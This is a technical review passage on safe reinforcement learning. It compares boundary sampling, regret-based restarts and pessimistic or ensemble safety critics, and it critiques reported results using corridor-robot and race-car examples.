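With noisy labels, the sampler needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. In 2005, Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle rule for finding where an unknown function crosses a threshold $h$. A statistical model gives every candidate point $x$ an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The next measurement goes to the point with the highest value of

$$1.96\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)-h| .$$

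This score is positive when the 95% interval around the estimate contains the threshold, so that the model cannot yet tell which side the point is on. Take a worst-case critic with a threshold of zero, whose estimates are in metres and negative for safe states:

| Candidate state | Estimate | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the estimated boundary, many records nearby | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
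| Further inside, few records nearby | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Far from any known danger | −1.50 | 0.10 | −1.30 |

The second state has the highest score, although the first is much closer to the estimated boundary. Another measurement at the first state would move the estimate by a centimetre or two, while one at the second could move it by tens of centimetres.

In 2013, Gotovos and colleagues replaced the fixed multiplier of 1.96 with one that grows as measurements accumulate. They proved an upper bound on the number of measurements needed to classify every candidate correctly, up to a chosen tolerance and with high probability. Their proof relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies $\sigma(x)$ directly. A neural network does not, so designers usually substitute the disagreement between several critics, but this does not reveal errors where none of the critics has trained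 on a failure.

### Computing trajectories that barely stay safe

A designer who knows the equations of motion can calculate where the boundary is instead of searching for it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew et al., 2026) does this for a car that must stay within 3 metres of the centreline of an oval race track. The car's state has eight variables, including speed, position, steering angle and turning rate.

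Their starting point is that a car which only just stays on the track touches the edge while moving parallel to it. If it were still moving outwards at that moment, it would leave the track. Let $h(x)$ be positive on the track and zero at its edge, and let the car move according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control. At the moment of contact, $T$, a barely safe trajectory satisfies

$$h(x_T)=0,\qquad p_T=\nabla h(x_T),\qquad p_T^{\top}\dot x_T=0 .$$

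The vector $p$ measures how much a small change in each state variable would change the final distance to the edge. The last condition states that the car has no speed across the edge. Before contact, Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, gives

$$\dot p_t=-\big(\nabla f(x_t)+\nabla g(x_t)\,u_t\big)^{\top}p_t,\qquad u_t=\arg\max_{w}\;p_t^{\top}g(x_t)\,w ,$$

so at every moment the car uses whichever permitted control $w$ does most to keep it inside.

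For the corridor robot, we can solve these equations by hand. The function $h$ is the distance to the wall, so contact with no speed across the edge means touching the wall at 0 metres per second. At $s$ seconds before contact, an extra metre per second of speed would reduce the final distance by $s$ metres, so the best control is full braking. The robot's speed at that time is therefore $v = 10s$, and its distance from the wall is $5s^2$. For example, 0.4 seconds before contact, it is 0.8 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second. Eliminating $s$ gives a distance of $v^2/20$, which is exactly the constraint boundary, without using any crash data.

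For the car, the trajectories must be computed numerically. The program picks random states on the track, uses gradient descent to move each one to a point that satisfies the contact conditions, and then integrates the equations backwards in time. Every state along the resulting trajectory is a candidate training sample. The equations are necessary but not sufficient conditions, so some of these trajectories may not lie on the true boundary. For example, the car could barely avoid one edge of the track after already crossing the other.

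Dallas and colleagues use the samples to train DeepReach, which learns reachability values without any recorded crashes. Training penalises the network wherever its values violate the differential equation that the true values satisfy. Sampling near the boundary therefore changes where training enforces the equation most strictly, but does not supply more failure labels.

In every training set, 40% of the samples come from the interior of the track. The other 60% come from the computed trajectories or, in the baseline, from uniform sampling near the boundary. Random sideways shifts of up to 10 centimetres put some of these samples on the safe side and some on the unsafe side. Both methods concentrate samples near the boundary, so the experiment does not show how either compares with sampling the whole state space evenly.

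The difference matters because the track edge and the constraint boundary can be far apart. In the corridor, sampling within 10 centimetres of the wall at every speed would miss the boundary at 4 metres per second by 70 centimetres. Dallas and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling around the edge may be good enough for a system that can change direction instantly, because the edge and the boundary coincide in such a system.

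### Results on the race track

Dallas and colleagues trained four networks with different random seeds for each setting. After 30,000 epochs (rounds of training), the computed trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for networks with two hidden layers, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 for networks with three. The gap narrowed with longer training, and failure rates fell to 0.08. The task was harder over a longer horizon. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, the computed trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.35 to 0.16 for a horizon of 4.5 seconds, and from 0.47 to 0.36 for 6 seconds.

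The paper does not define "failure rate". It could be the share of states rated safe from which the car leaves the track, or the share of all test runs that end off the track, and neither is a false-negative rate.

A second measure compares each learned safe set with a reference set. It divides the region that both sets contain by the region that at least one of them contains, so 1 is a perfect match:

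| Hidden layers | Epochs | Overlap, baseline | Overlap, computed trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The small network with computed trajectories did about as well after 30,000 epochs as the larger baseline network after 70,000. More data did not clearly improve the baseline. At 50,000 epochs, the three-layer baseline had an overlap of 0.63 with 45,000 samples and 0.57 with 60,000, a difference within the spread between seeds. For this car, the location of the samples seems to matter more than their number.

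Overlap does not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. The best evidence about missed dangers is a map of the safe sets at 10.5 metres per second, for two-layer networks after 50,000 epochs. The network trained with computed trajectories reproduced the shape of the reference set, while the baseline's safe set was too large and included states that were unsafe according to the reference.

The reference is itself a DeepReach network, because nobody can compute the exact safe set for a system with eight variables. It has three layers of 512 neurons, the same size as the three-layer networks in the test, but it was trained for 300,000 epochs on 110,000 samples. If DeepReach tends to misjudge some part of the track however long it trains, the reference and the test networks would share the error, and the overlap would not reveal it. The paper also does not specify which sampling scheme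 produced the reference's training data.

Dallas and colleagues then tested a learned filter in a real car with a human driver. The filter cut the motor torque before turns, changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, and kept the car on the track. In one turn, the car left the track in a simulation that used only the driver's inputs. They did not test a baseline filter in the car, so the test shows that the filter works but not that the sampling made the difference.

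### Removing the costliest runs

Keswani and colleagues removed data instead of adding it. In their test with the lowest-cost 20% of trajectories, the policies stayed within the cost limit but generally earned less reward.

The data that remained after selection still contained violations for the critic to learn from. Their average cost per run was 10.5 in AntVelocity, 10.8 in HalfCheetah and 18.9 in Hopper, all above the limit of 10 for these tasks.

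The fall in return can be explained without the critic. In these speed tasks, the runs with the highest cost are probably also among the fastest. A policy that has to stay close to recorded actions would then have fewer fast runs to imitate, and would earn less return even with a perfect critic.

Comparison with a random subset of the same size would help separate the effect of the selection from the effect of having less data. The paper has a similar comparison for only one of the three tasks, HalfCheetah, where the return was 0.95 with all the data, 0.90 with a random quarter and 0.94 with the lowest-cost fifth. Neither reduction lowered the return much, so the HalfCheetah results are weak evidence about the other two tasks, where return fell sharply.

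Keswani and colleagues did not remeasure the critic's miss rate after removing the data. A slow policy has zero cost even if its critic would classify every dangerous action as safe. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can stay safe with fewer costly runs, but not that its critic can detect danger without near-boundary data. It does not contradict the race track results, because those depend on how well the network rates individual states.

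### Checking the border of a learned safe set

Some methods sample on the boundary because their safety condition only has to hold there. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) trains a network whose zero level set is the boundary of a proposed safe set. A system can leave this set only by crossing the boundary. If some permitted control can prevent the crossing at every boundary point, the whole set is safe and the interior does not need testing.

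Training alternates between searching for bad border states and correcting the network on them. To find a border point, the program picks a random state inside the set and another close to it, and keeps the point where the line between them crosses the border, if it does. It then moves 500 such points along the border in 20 small steps, towards states where even the best permitted control fails by the largest amount. The network trains on the worst of these points, and half of each new batch starts from the previous round's points.

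Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter that balances a pendulum, which has ten state variables. The best permitted control could keep the system from leaving the learned set at 99.0% of its border, compared with 78.7% for a hand-designed function. In simulated flights that started inside the learned set, the quadcopter stayed inside at least 99% of the time. The worst error they found was still about half as large as the worst one for the hand-designed function.

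This was a good result in 2022, but it does not isolate the effect of the sampling, because Liu and colleagues did not train the same network on evenly spread samples. The hand-designed function had only a few adjustable parameters, so the network may have performed better because it is more flexible.

Checking only the border also favors a tiny set, because the border condition is easy to satisfy for a small set around a resting quadcopter. Liu and colleagues added a loss term that rewards a larger set, and raising its weight from 0 to 200 more than tripled the set's volume. A cost critic with the same problem would miss few unsafe states but would flag almost all safe states as unsafe.

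Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, go further and prove that their learned set is safe. They divide the state space into triangles with a recorded state at each corner. To cover the space between the corners, the proof adds a margin that grows with the size of the triangle, so large triangles make the provably safe set smaller. The method therefore adds recorded states in the triangles that the boundary crosses, which splits them and reduces the margin there.

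In a test with two state variables, Strong and colleagues started from a coarse grid of 36 records and ended with 453, mostly near the boundary. The resulting safe set came close to the largest possible one. The paper also solves this problem with a uniform grid of 441 records but does not compare the sizes of the two safe sets, so it does not show that concentrating records near the boundary reduces the number needed.

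If Strong and colleagues have too few records near the border, their set shrinks, because the proof fails wherever the data are too coarse. A cost critic has no such proof, so it may predict that unsafe states are safe where its data are too coarse. The proof requires the designer to know a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes from one state to the next. It also requires dividing the space into triangles, which becomes difficult beyond about six variables.

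### Restarting where the policy does badly

A simulator can place a policy directly in the states it most needs to learn from, which it may otherwise rarely reach. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) store states during training and regularly run the current policy many times from each one to measure how often it succeeds. They then estimate the policy's regret, which is the best success rate so far from similar states minus the current one. One version of the method starts later training runs more often from states with high regret, and the other more often replays the records of runs that began in those states.

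Regret separates states that the policy handles badly from states that no policy could handle. When the corridor robot is 0.6 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, every policy crashes, so the state has zero regret and further training there is useless. At 0.9 metres the robot can stop, so a policy that still crashes there has high regret. Many of the restarts should therefore fall just on the safe side of the constraint boundary, even though the method never estimates that boundary.

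However, the estimate can make a difficult state look hopeless. If no earlier policy ever stopped from around 0.9 metres, the best recorded success rate there is zero, even if stopping is possible. Gros and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming a perfect success rate for regions they have not yet evaluated, and by giving every stored state a small minimum chance of selection.

They tested the method on Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall and sometimes fails to accelerate as commanded. On one map, the trained car reached the finish with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a standard deep Q-network and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which also restarts from stored states but does not account for how well the policy performs there. Restarting seems to account for much of the improvement, and the choice of states for some more. The network estimates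 reward instead of cost, so the results show better driving but don't measure how well the network recognises danger.

Restarts avoid the inflated risk estimates that replaying old failures can cause in a cost critic. If an action in some state leads to a crash 10% of the time, restarting there and taking that action 1,000 times produces about 100 crashes and 900 safe outcomes, so the estimate stays near 10% and becomes more precise. The critic also trains on new crashes rather than repeated copies of old ones.

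### Expanding outward from familiar states

On a real robot, a designer cannot restart from a state just before a crash. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead train a safety filter entirely inside a learned model of the robot's motion. The model consists of several networks, and their predictions show how certain it is about the next state. The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the state is safe and the model is certain, and it receives a large penalty as soon as either condition fails. It therefore learns to treat unfamiliar states like failures.

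The robot then practises its task with the filter on. This produces new data near the edge of the familiar region, the model improves there, and the next filter lets the robot go a little further. If the corridor robot has only ever braked from 1.5 metres or more, the first filter might stop it at 1.4 metres, the next at 1.3, and so on until the model predicts a collision. Outward expansion is slower but safer than the straddle rule, which would send the robot straight to the most informative state.

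Eisele and colleagues compared their method with three others over ten random seeds on two tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a target while balancing a pole, and in the other, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables had to walk quickly. Their method had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others, and at most one failure per run on the cart. Among the safe methods, it performed best on the cart task and matched the best on the robot task. A method that ignored safety earned more reward in both tasks.

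The familiar region grew a lot on the cart, where the initial data were far from the target, but less on the walker, where performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider this a limitation in systems with many variables, where a region can expand in far more directions than the robot has time to explore.

They also sample close to the boundary when simulating runs in the model. After a simulated run fails, they start new runs from states a chosen number of steps before the failure, early enough that a better filter could still have prevented it. They add restarts from high-reward runs so that the filter does not become needlessly strict where the robot performs well. When they replaced both kinds of restart with ordinary starting states on the cart task, failures rose and performance fell slightly.

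Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing near-boundary sampling for a critic that learns from data. The result supports such sampling, but the experiment removed two kinds of restart at once and counted failures of the whole system. The extra failures could come from a critic that misses more dangers or from a filter that responds to them less well.

### Crashes and blind spots

Searching for the boundary on a real machine means crossing it. In the bisection example, the first ten trials are at 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 metres and so on, and five of them hit the wall. The designer could start at 1.95 metres and move 10 centimetres closer each time. This search makes twelve safe stops before crashing once, at 0.75 metres, and locates the boundary to within 10 centimetres. Bisection gets to within about 6 centimetres in five trials but crashes twice. The slower search is better if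 avoiding a crash is worth more than a few extra safe trials.

A continuous measurement can locate the boundary without a crash. If a robot brakes fully from 1 metre away and records that it stopped 20 centimetres short of the wall, one safe trial has shown that the boundary is at 0.8 metres, as long as the brakes always perform the same. Designers of real systems may therefore gain more from a better sensor than from a better sampling rule.

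The other danger is that the estimated boundary is in the wrong place, or that a second one exists. Suppose the critic has learned about the wall at the end of the corridor but not about the side door that occasionally opens into the robot's path. Sampling near the estimated boundary collects thousands of records in front of the wall and none beside the door. The straddle rule does not help if the critic's uncertainty beside the door is low, because an estimate of −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores −1.4. Outward expansion can fail in the same way. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish oil from dry floor, every network in the model may predict normal braking on the oil with low uncertainty.

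Dallas and colleagues do not have this problem, because they know where the track edges are and how the car moves. A critic that has to learn about hazards from data needs some samples from the region it rates as safe. Suppose an unknown hazard lies away from the estimated boundary and takes up 0.01% of that region, and the designer can collect 10,000 samples. If all the samples are spread evenly over the region, the chance of missing the hazard is 37%. If 60% go to the estimated boundary and 40% are spread evenly, the chance rises to 67%. If all of them go to the estimated boundary, none will land in the hazard.

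## Is a deliberately pessimistic critic a better remedy than rebalancing?

Reweighting, replay and boundary sampling change the data that a critic learns from, whereas pessimism raises the critic's risk estimates without changing the data. Pessimism needs no extra failures, and it counteracts a kind of underestimation that would remain even if safe and unsafe examples were balanced.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

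Suppose two actions have the same true cost. The critic's estimate for each is either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability and independently of the other, so each estimate is right on average. The lower of the two is too high only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it is therefore below the true cost:

$$0.25\times 0.1+0.75\times(-0.1)=-0.05 .$$

With 16 equally costly actions, at least one estimate is almost certainly too low, and the minimum is about 0.1 below the truth.

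If a critic uses this minimum as its training target, the bias builds up like any other bootstrapping error. With two such actions at every step it reaches $0.05\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.8 and almost 5 at 0.99. (A critic that outputs probabilities would reach zero long before that.)

The bias disappears when the actions' true costs differ enough. If the true costs are 0.1 and 0.5, errors of 0.1 never change which action looks safer, and the minimum estimate is right on average. Rebalancing does not remove the bias, because the estimates in the example were already right on average. A larger weight on failures could hide the bias by raising all estimates, but only more data or a better network would make the errors smaller.

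Many critics never take an explicit minimum. They evaluate the action that the policy would choose, but training teaches the policy to choose actions with low estimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* adapts an argument about this from reward learning. Starting from the same policy, take one small step that lowers the true cost $Q^*$, which gives $\pi$, and one that lowers the critic's estimate $\hat Q$, which gives $\hat\pi$. Then, on average over states,

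$$\hat Q(s,\hat\pi(s))\;\le\;\hat Q(s,\pi(s))\;\le\;Q^*(s,\pi(s))\;\le\;Q^*(s,\hat\pi(s)) .$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does best on the measure it was trained to lower. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate cost to begin with, so the argument does not cover a critic that starts out too cautious, as SQRL's did.

### A memory of unsafe states

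The same paper tested whether two standard methods underestimate cost by comparing their critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training in several environments. The paper shows this only in plots, and the gap doesn't establish the cause, because a critic trained on too few failures would show the same gap.

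The paper's remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to any new state that resembles them. If $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of the ten nearest stored states, the extra cost is

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{d_i^2+0.001}} .$$

This value is 3.2 if all ten stored states coincide with the new one, 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if all ten are at a distance of 1. MICE rescales these values and adds them to the critic's training target with a weight $\beta$, which rises when the critic underestimates the cost of recorded runs and falls when the critic overestimates it. MICE also multiplies $\beta$ by a factor that shrinks towards zero during training, so that the critic can converge to the true cost. The same factor shrinks the adjustments to $\beta$, so $\beta$ would barely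 respond to a new underestimate late in training.

Resemblance to a crash is a crude measure of danger. Suppose the memory holds two contacts with the corridor wall, one at 0.5 metres per second and one at 4. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second can still stop easily when it is 5 centimetres from the wall, but a robot moving at 4 metres per second can't stop in time from 0.6 metres away. If we measure the distance between states directly in metres and metres per second, the slower robot gets about ten times as much extra cost as the faster one, even though only the faster one will crash. Bootstrapping still has to carry the real cost of the crash back to the faster robot's state.

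The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds. It reduced violations on the navigation tasks and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit of 25 throughout training. The paper calls this zero constraint violations, although individual steps could still be unsafe. The critic's estimates moved close to the true cost.

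A further test suggests that where the extra cost is added matters more than its size. When the researchers replaced the extra cost with a constant, performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for both safe and dangerous states, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the safe ones.

MICE shares a limitation with rebalancing. Its memory contains only recorded failures, so it doesn't make the critic more pessimistic near a hazard that the robot has never hit.

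### Raising estimates for unfamiliar actions

An older method does without recorded failures. In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added a term to the critic's squared error that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the data:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

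Here $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. For a critic that stores its values in a table, setting the slope to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{d(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $d(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records from state $s$ that contain action $a$. The estimate rises if the policy takes the action more often than the data do.

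Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and, in a given state, the corridor robot coasted in 20% of the records and braked in 80%. If the policy now coasts 60% of the time, the cost estimate for coasting rises by 0.2 and the one for braking falls by 0.05. This is useful because the policy is shifting towards an action with little data, and the correction works even if the data contain no crashes.

The effect is less useful in the reverse case, where the data come from a reckless early policy that coasted 80% of the time and the current policy brakes 90% of the time. The estimate for coasting falls by about 0.09, and the one for braking rises by 0.35, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block safe braking. The extra term ensures overestimation only on average over the policy's own actions, but a filter has to evaluate each action separately.

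Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_C-\Delta\right).$$

$\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, and $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in future cost that the new policy's actions would cause in any state. More pessimism lowers the bound, but the $\epsilon_C$ term can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta=0.01$, that term equals $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.001 adds 1.4, more than any probability can be. An average overestimate of 0.014 would cancel that, but the theorem does not establish whether training produces one.

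In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. One of those also had a safety critic but relied on disagreement within an ensemble (several separately trained copies of the critic). Both eventually had almost no failures, but the conservative critic reached that point much sooner. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, it had quite a few failures early on because the critic was still inaccurate. The method still benefited from labelled examples of danger, so pessimism did not replace them here.

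### Bounds from several critics

An ensemble of critics can be made pessimistic by raising the cost estimate when the critics disagree. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train four cost critics and use their mean plus two standard deviations as the pessimistic estimate. If the critics estimate 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, the mean is 0.10 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.33. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the maximum over four critics, so that one low estimate is not enough to classify an action as safe. In the same example, the maximum is 0.30.

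The right amount of pessimism depends on how many actions compete. Return to estimates that are 0.1 too high or too low, and suppose that the critics' errors are independent. We take the maximum over the critics for each action and then the minimum over the actions. The average error is:

| Equally costly actions | One critic | Maximum of two | Maximum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
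| 2 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| 16 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Two critics almost exactly cancel the bias from two actions but barely reduce the bias from 16. Four critics still don't fully cancel the bias from 16 actions, and they clearly overestimate when there are only one or two actions.

The weakness of an ensemble is that its critics may not err independently. If all four critics return 0.02 for a dangerous action, the mean, the maximum and the upper bound are all 0.02. Hou and colleagues warn that agreement can reflect a shared bias. Such a bias could arise in their own ensemble because its five critics all train on the same bootstrapped target, so an error in the target reaches all of them. Each critic skips a random 20% of the records, but the selection changes at every update. After five updates that include a given record, the chance that a particular critic has skipped it every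 time is 0.03%. The critics therefore train on nearly the same data, and most of their differences must come from their random starting weights and the order of training.

Disagreement among critics still gives some information about which regions are missing from the training data. Hou and colleagues removed one region from the data, retrained the critics, and tested whether disagreement could be used to identify that region. Removing it raised the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.17 and 0.10 in two comparisons with critics that had lost the same amount of data without the targeted gap. However, disagreement doesn't show whether a missing region is dangerous, and a region with many safe records but no recorded failures isn't missing from the data.

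Hou and colleagues penalize the policy for disagreement between critics, without changing the cost estimates. Removing the penalty changed the balance between reward and the worst costs differently in each of three tasks, and ten critics were not clearly better than five.

Guo and colleagues use their bound to decide whether the next update should pursue reward or reduce cost. On four DSRL speed tasks, their policies stayed within the cost limit and earned normalised rewards of 0.68 to 0.88. They also add a pessimistic term to the critic's loss and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. They did not test the method without the bound, so the bound's contribution is unclear.

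### When pessimism stalls learning

A critic can be too pessimistic for one robot and not pessimistic enough for another, as CPQ's results in Guo and colleagues' comparison show. CPQ assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions and learns about reward only from actions it considers safe. In the Ant task, its cost was zero but its normalised reward was −1.01, which is worse than the worst run in the data. In Walker2D, its reward was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for Guo and colleagues' method. Yet in HalfCheetah, its cost was almost 15 times the limit.

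A probability cannot exceed 1, so strong pessimism pushes the estimates toward 1 and shrinks the differences between them. Suppose two actions have true risks of 0.2 and 0.6, and pessimism multiplies the odds of failure by 55. The estimates become 0.93 and 0.99, and the gap between them falls from 0.4 to 0.06. A filter could still separate the two actions with a threshold of 0.95, but a policy trained on the critic's gradient would get little signal about which action is safer.

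Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, make their cost critics pessimistic. Each critic predicts a range of possible total costs, and they discard the lowest predictions. This worked well in speed tasks, where the robot gets a cost signal as soon as it goes too fast. They switched off this discarding in navigation tasks with sparse rewards and costs, because discarding too much can suppress learning. Their reward critics discard the highest predictions in the same way, so the suppression may not come from the cost critics.

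Although Li and colleagues use a pessimistic method, their navigation agent still underestimated cost early in training and exceeded its limit. They conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse, and they suggest prioritized replay as a possible improvement.

### Concentrating the pessimism

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to avoid flattening by applying pessimism only where the critic is unsure and the risk is high. Their Uncertain Safety Critic scores each example by comparing its gradient $g$, the direction in which it pushes the critic's parameters, with the gradients $g_i$ of a batch:

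$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g .$$

The small constant $\delta$ keeps the calculation stable. The score $u$ is low if many examples in the batch push in the same direction and high if few do. The weight on the pessimistic term is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. A familiar, low-risk example with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01, while an unfamiliar, high-risk one with a score of 1 gets 1.39.

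The doubling relies on the critic's own estimate, so it misses dangers that the critic rates as harmless. As printed, the pessimistic term also oddly raises the estimate for the recorded action and lowers it for random ones, which is the opposite of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' term. The sign is worth checking in the published code before reusing the method.

After each update, the method also picks the examples with the highest scores and trains the critic towards values interpolated from confidently rated neighbours. This sharpens the estimates between known dangerous and known safe states. But if an isolated hazard has only safe neighbours, the method would teach the critic that the hazard is safe too.

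The average costs per episode were:

| Task | Cost limit | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

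Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, which matches the average reduction in cost relative to the agent without a safety critic. Compared with the plain critic, the pessimistic critic had a lower cost in only three of six tasks, and its cost exceeded the limit in four. It had a clearer advantage in reward, which was higher than with the plain critic in five tasks. In CarButton2, the reward was 7.69 rather than 2.48, though the cost was also higher.

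The conservative critic had a higher average cost than the plain one in four tasks. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but the results don't support the idea that more pessimism reliably means fewer violations.

Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' cost maps in CarGoal2 with the true hazards. The error in the slope was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new critic. This is direct evidence that uniform pessimism distorts the signal the policy learns from. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. It might therefore work well as a filter, even though it is a poor guide for training.

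### Different shortages, different remedies

Pessimism that raises every cost estimate by the same amount doesn't change how the critic ranks actions, so, like a class weight, it is equivalent to lowering the threshold. To do better than rebalancing, it has to raise the estimates for dangerous actions the critic would otherwise miss more than those for safe actions.

Suppose an ensemble of critics flags cases with a mean estimate above 0.1 and misses 20 of 100 dangers. All 20 are in a part of the state space with few records, which also contains 500 safe cases. The mean estimate there is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the critics. Adding two standard deviations raises the estimate to 0.15, which catches all 20 dangers but adds 500 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to just under 0.05 would do the same, but it would also flag safe cases elsewhere with estimates between 0.05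 and 0.1. If there are 1,000 of those, pessimism avoids 1,000 false alarms. But if the 20 dangers are in a well-covered area where the critics agree, pessimism still adds the 500 false alarms in the sparse area without catching any of the 20.

Rebalancing, by contrast, can help a network separate dangers from safe cases when the data contain similar failures, even where safe records are plentiful. It cannot help where nobody has recorded a failure. For the corridor robot, rebalancing suits the oil patch if an input reveals the oil and the robot has crashed there a few times, while pessimism suits a corridor that the robot has hardly visited. Neither method helps much with the side door if the robot has passed it thousands of times without incident, because the critics have plenty of data there and all of it is safe.

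None of the studies described here compares the two remedies at an equal false-alarm rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* combines rebalanced batches with a pessimistic ensemble, but its reported ablation does not separate their effects. Its filter also weakens part of the pessimism. When the estimates call for a safer action, the size of the correction is inversely proportional to

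$$\|a\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s ,$$

where $a$ is the slope of the safety estimate with respect to the action, $\sigma$ the disagreement between the critics and $\lambda_s$ a constant. If the two terms are equal, the filter makes only half the correction that it would make if the critics agreed. Disagreement thus lowers the safety estimate and at the same time softens the response to it.

### Recalibrating the threshold

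Before trying either remedy, a designer can train an ordinary critic and choose its threshold using held-out failures. This is the simplest baseline, and a more complicated method should have to beat it.

The designer collects the critic's estimates for $n$ held-out dangers, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest. The filter blocks every action with an estimate at or above it. If the next danger comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the first $k$, so the average miss rate is

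$$\frac{k}{n+1} .$$

With 99 held-out dangers and $k=5$, the miss rate is 5% on average over many possible held-out sets. With 19, the designer has to use the lowest estimate to get the same average. To be 95% confident that one particular filter's miss rate is below 5%, the designer needs about 60 dangers and has to use the lowest estimate.

Lowering the threshold to catch held-out dangers can cause more false alarms. If one of those dangers has an estimate of 0.001, the filter may have to block nearly everything to catch it. Changing the threshold can't fix a critic that ranks a danger below most safe actions, but better training, more data or well-placed pessimism could help. The missing comparison would involve setting the threshold this way for a plain, a rebalanced and a pessimistic critic, then counting each one's false alarms on the same safe cases.

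Bharadhwaj and colleagues do something similar during training. They reset the filter threshold in every round to

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V),$$

where $\hat V$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With a discount factor of 0.99 and their permitted failure probability of 0.03, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it turns negative as soon as failures exceed the limit. No probability can pass a negative threshold, so the filter simply takes the action with the lowest estimate, which brings back the minimum over noisy estimates. The rule responds to how often the agent fails, but it never checks which estimates the critic gave to the actions that led to those failures.

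Held-out calibration has drawbacks too. The failures used for it cannot also train the critic, which is a problem when there are only a few dozen. As in any test of a critic, $n$ should count crashes rather than steps. The designer also has to repeat the procedure when the policy changes, because a new policy leads to different dangers. Calibrating a threshold helps only when the critic is used as a filter. If the critic's estimates enter the policy's training as a penalty, their size and slope matter as well, and the designer has to correct the estimates themselves.
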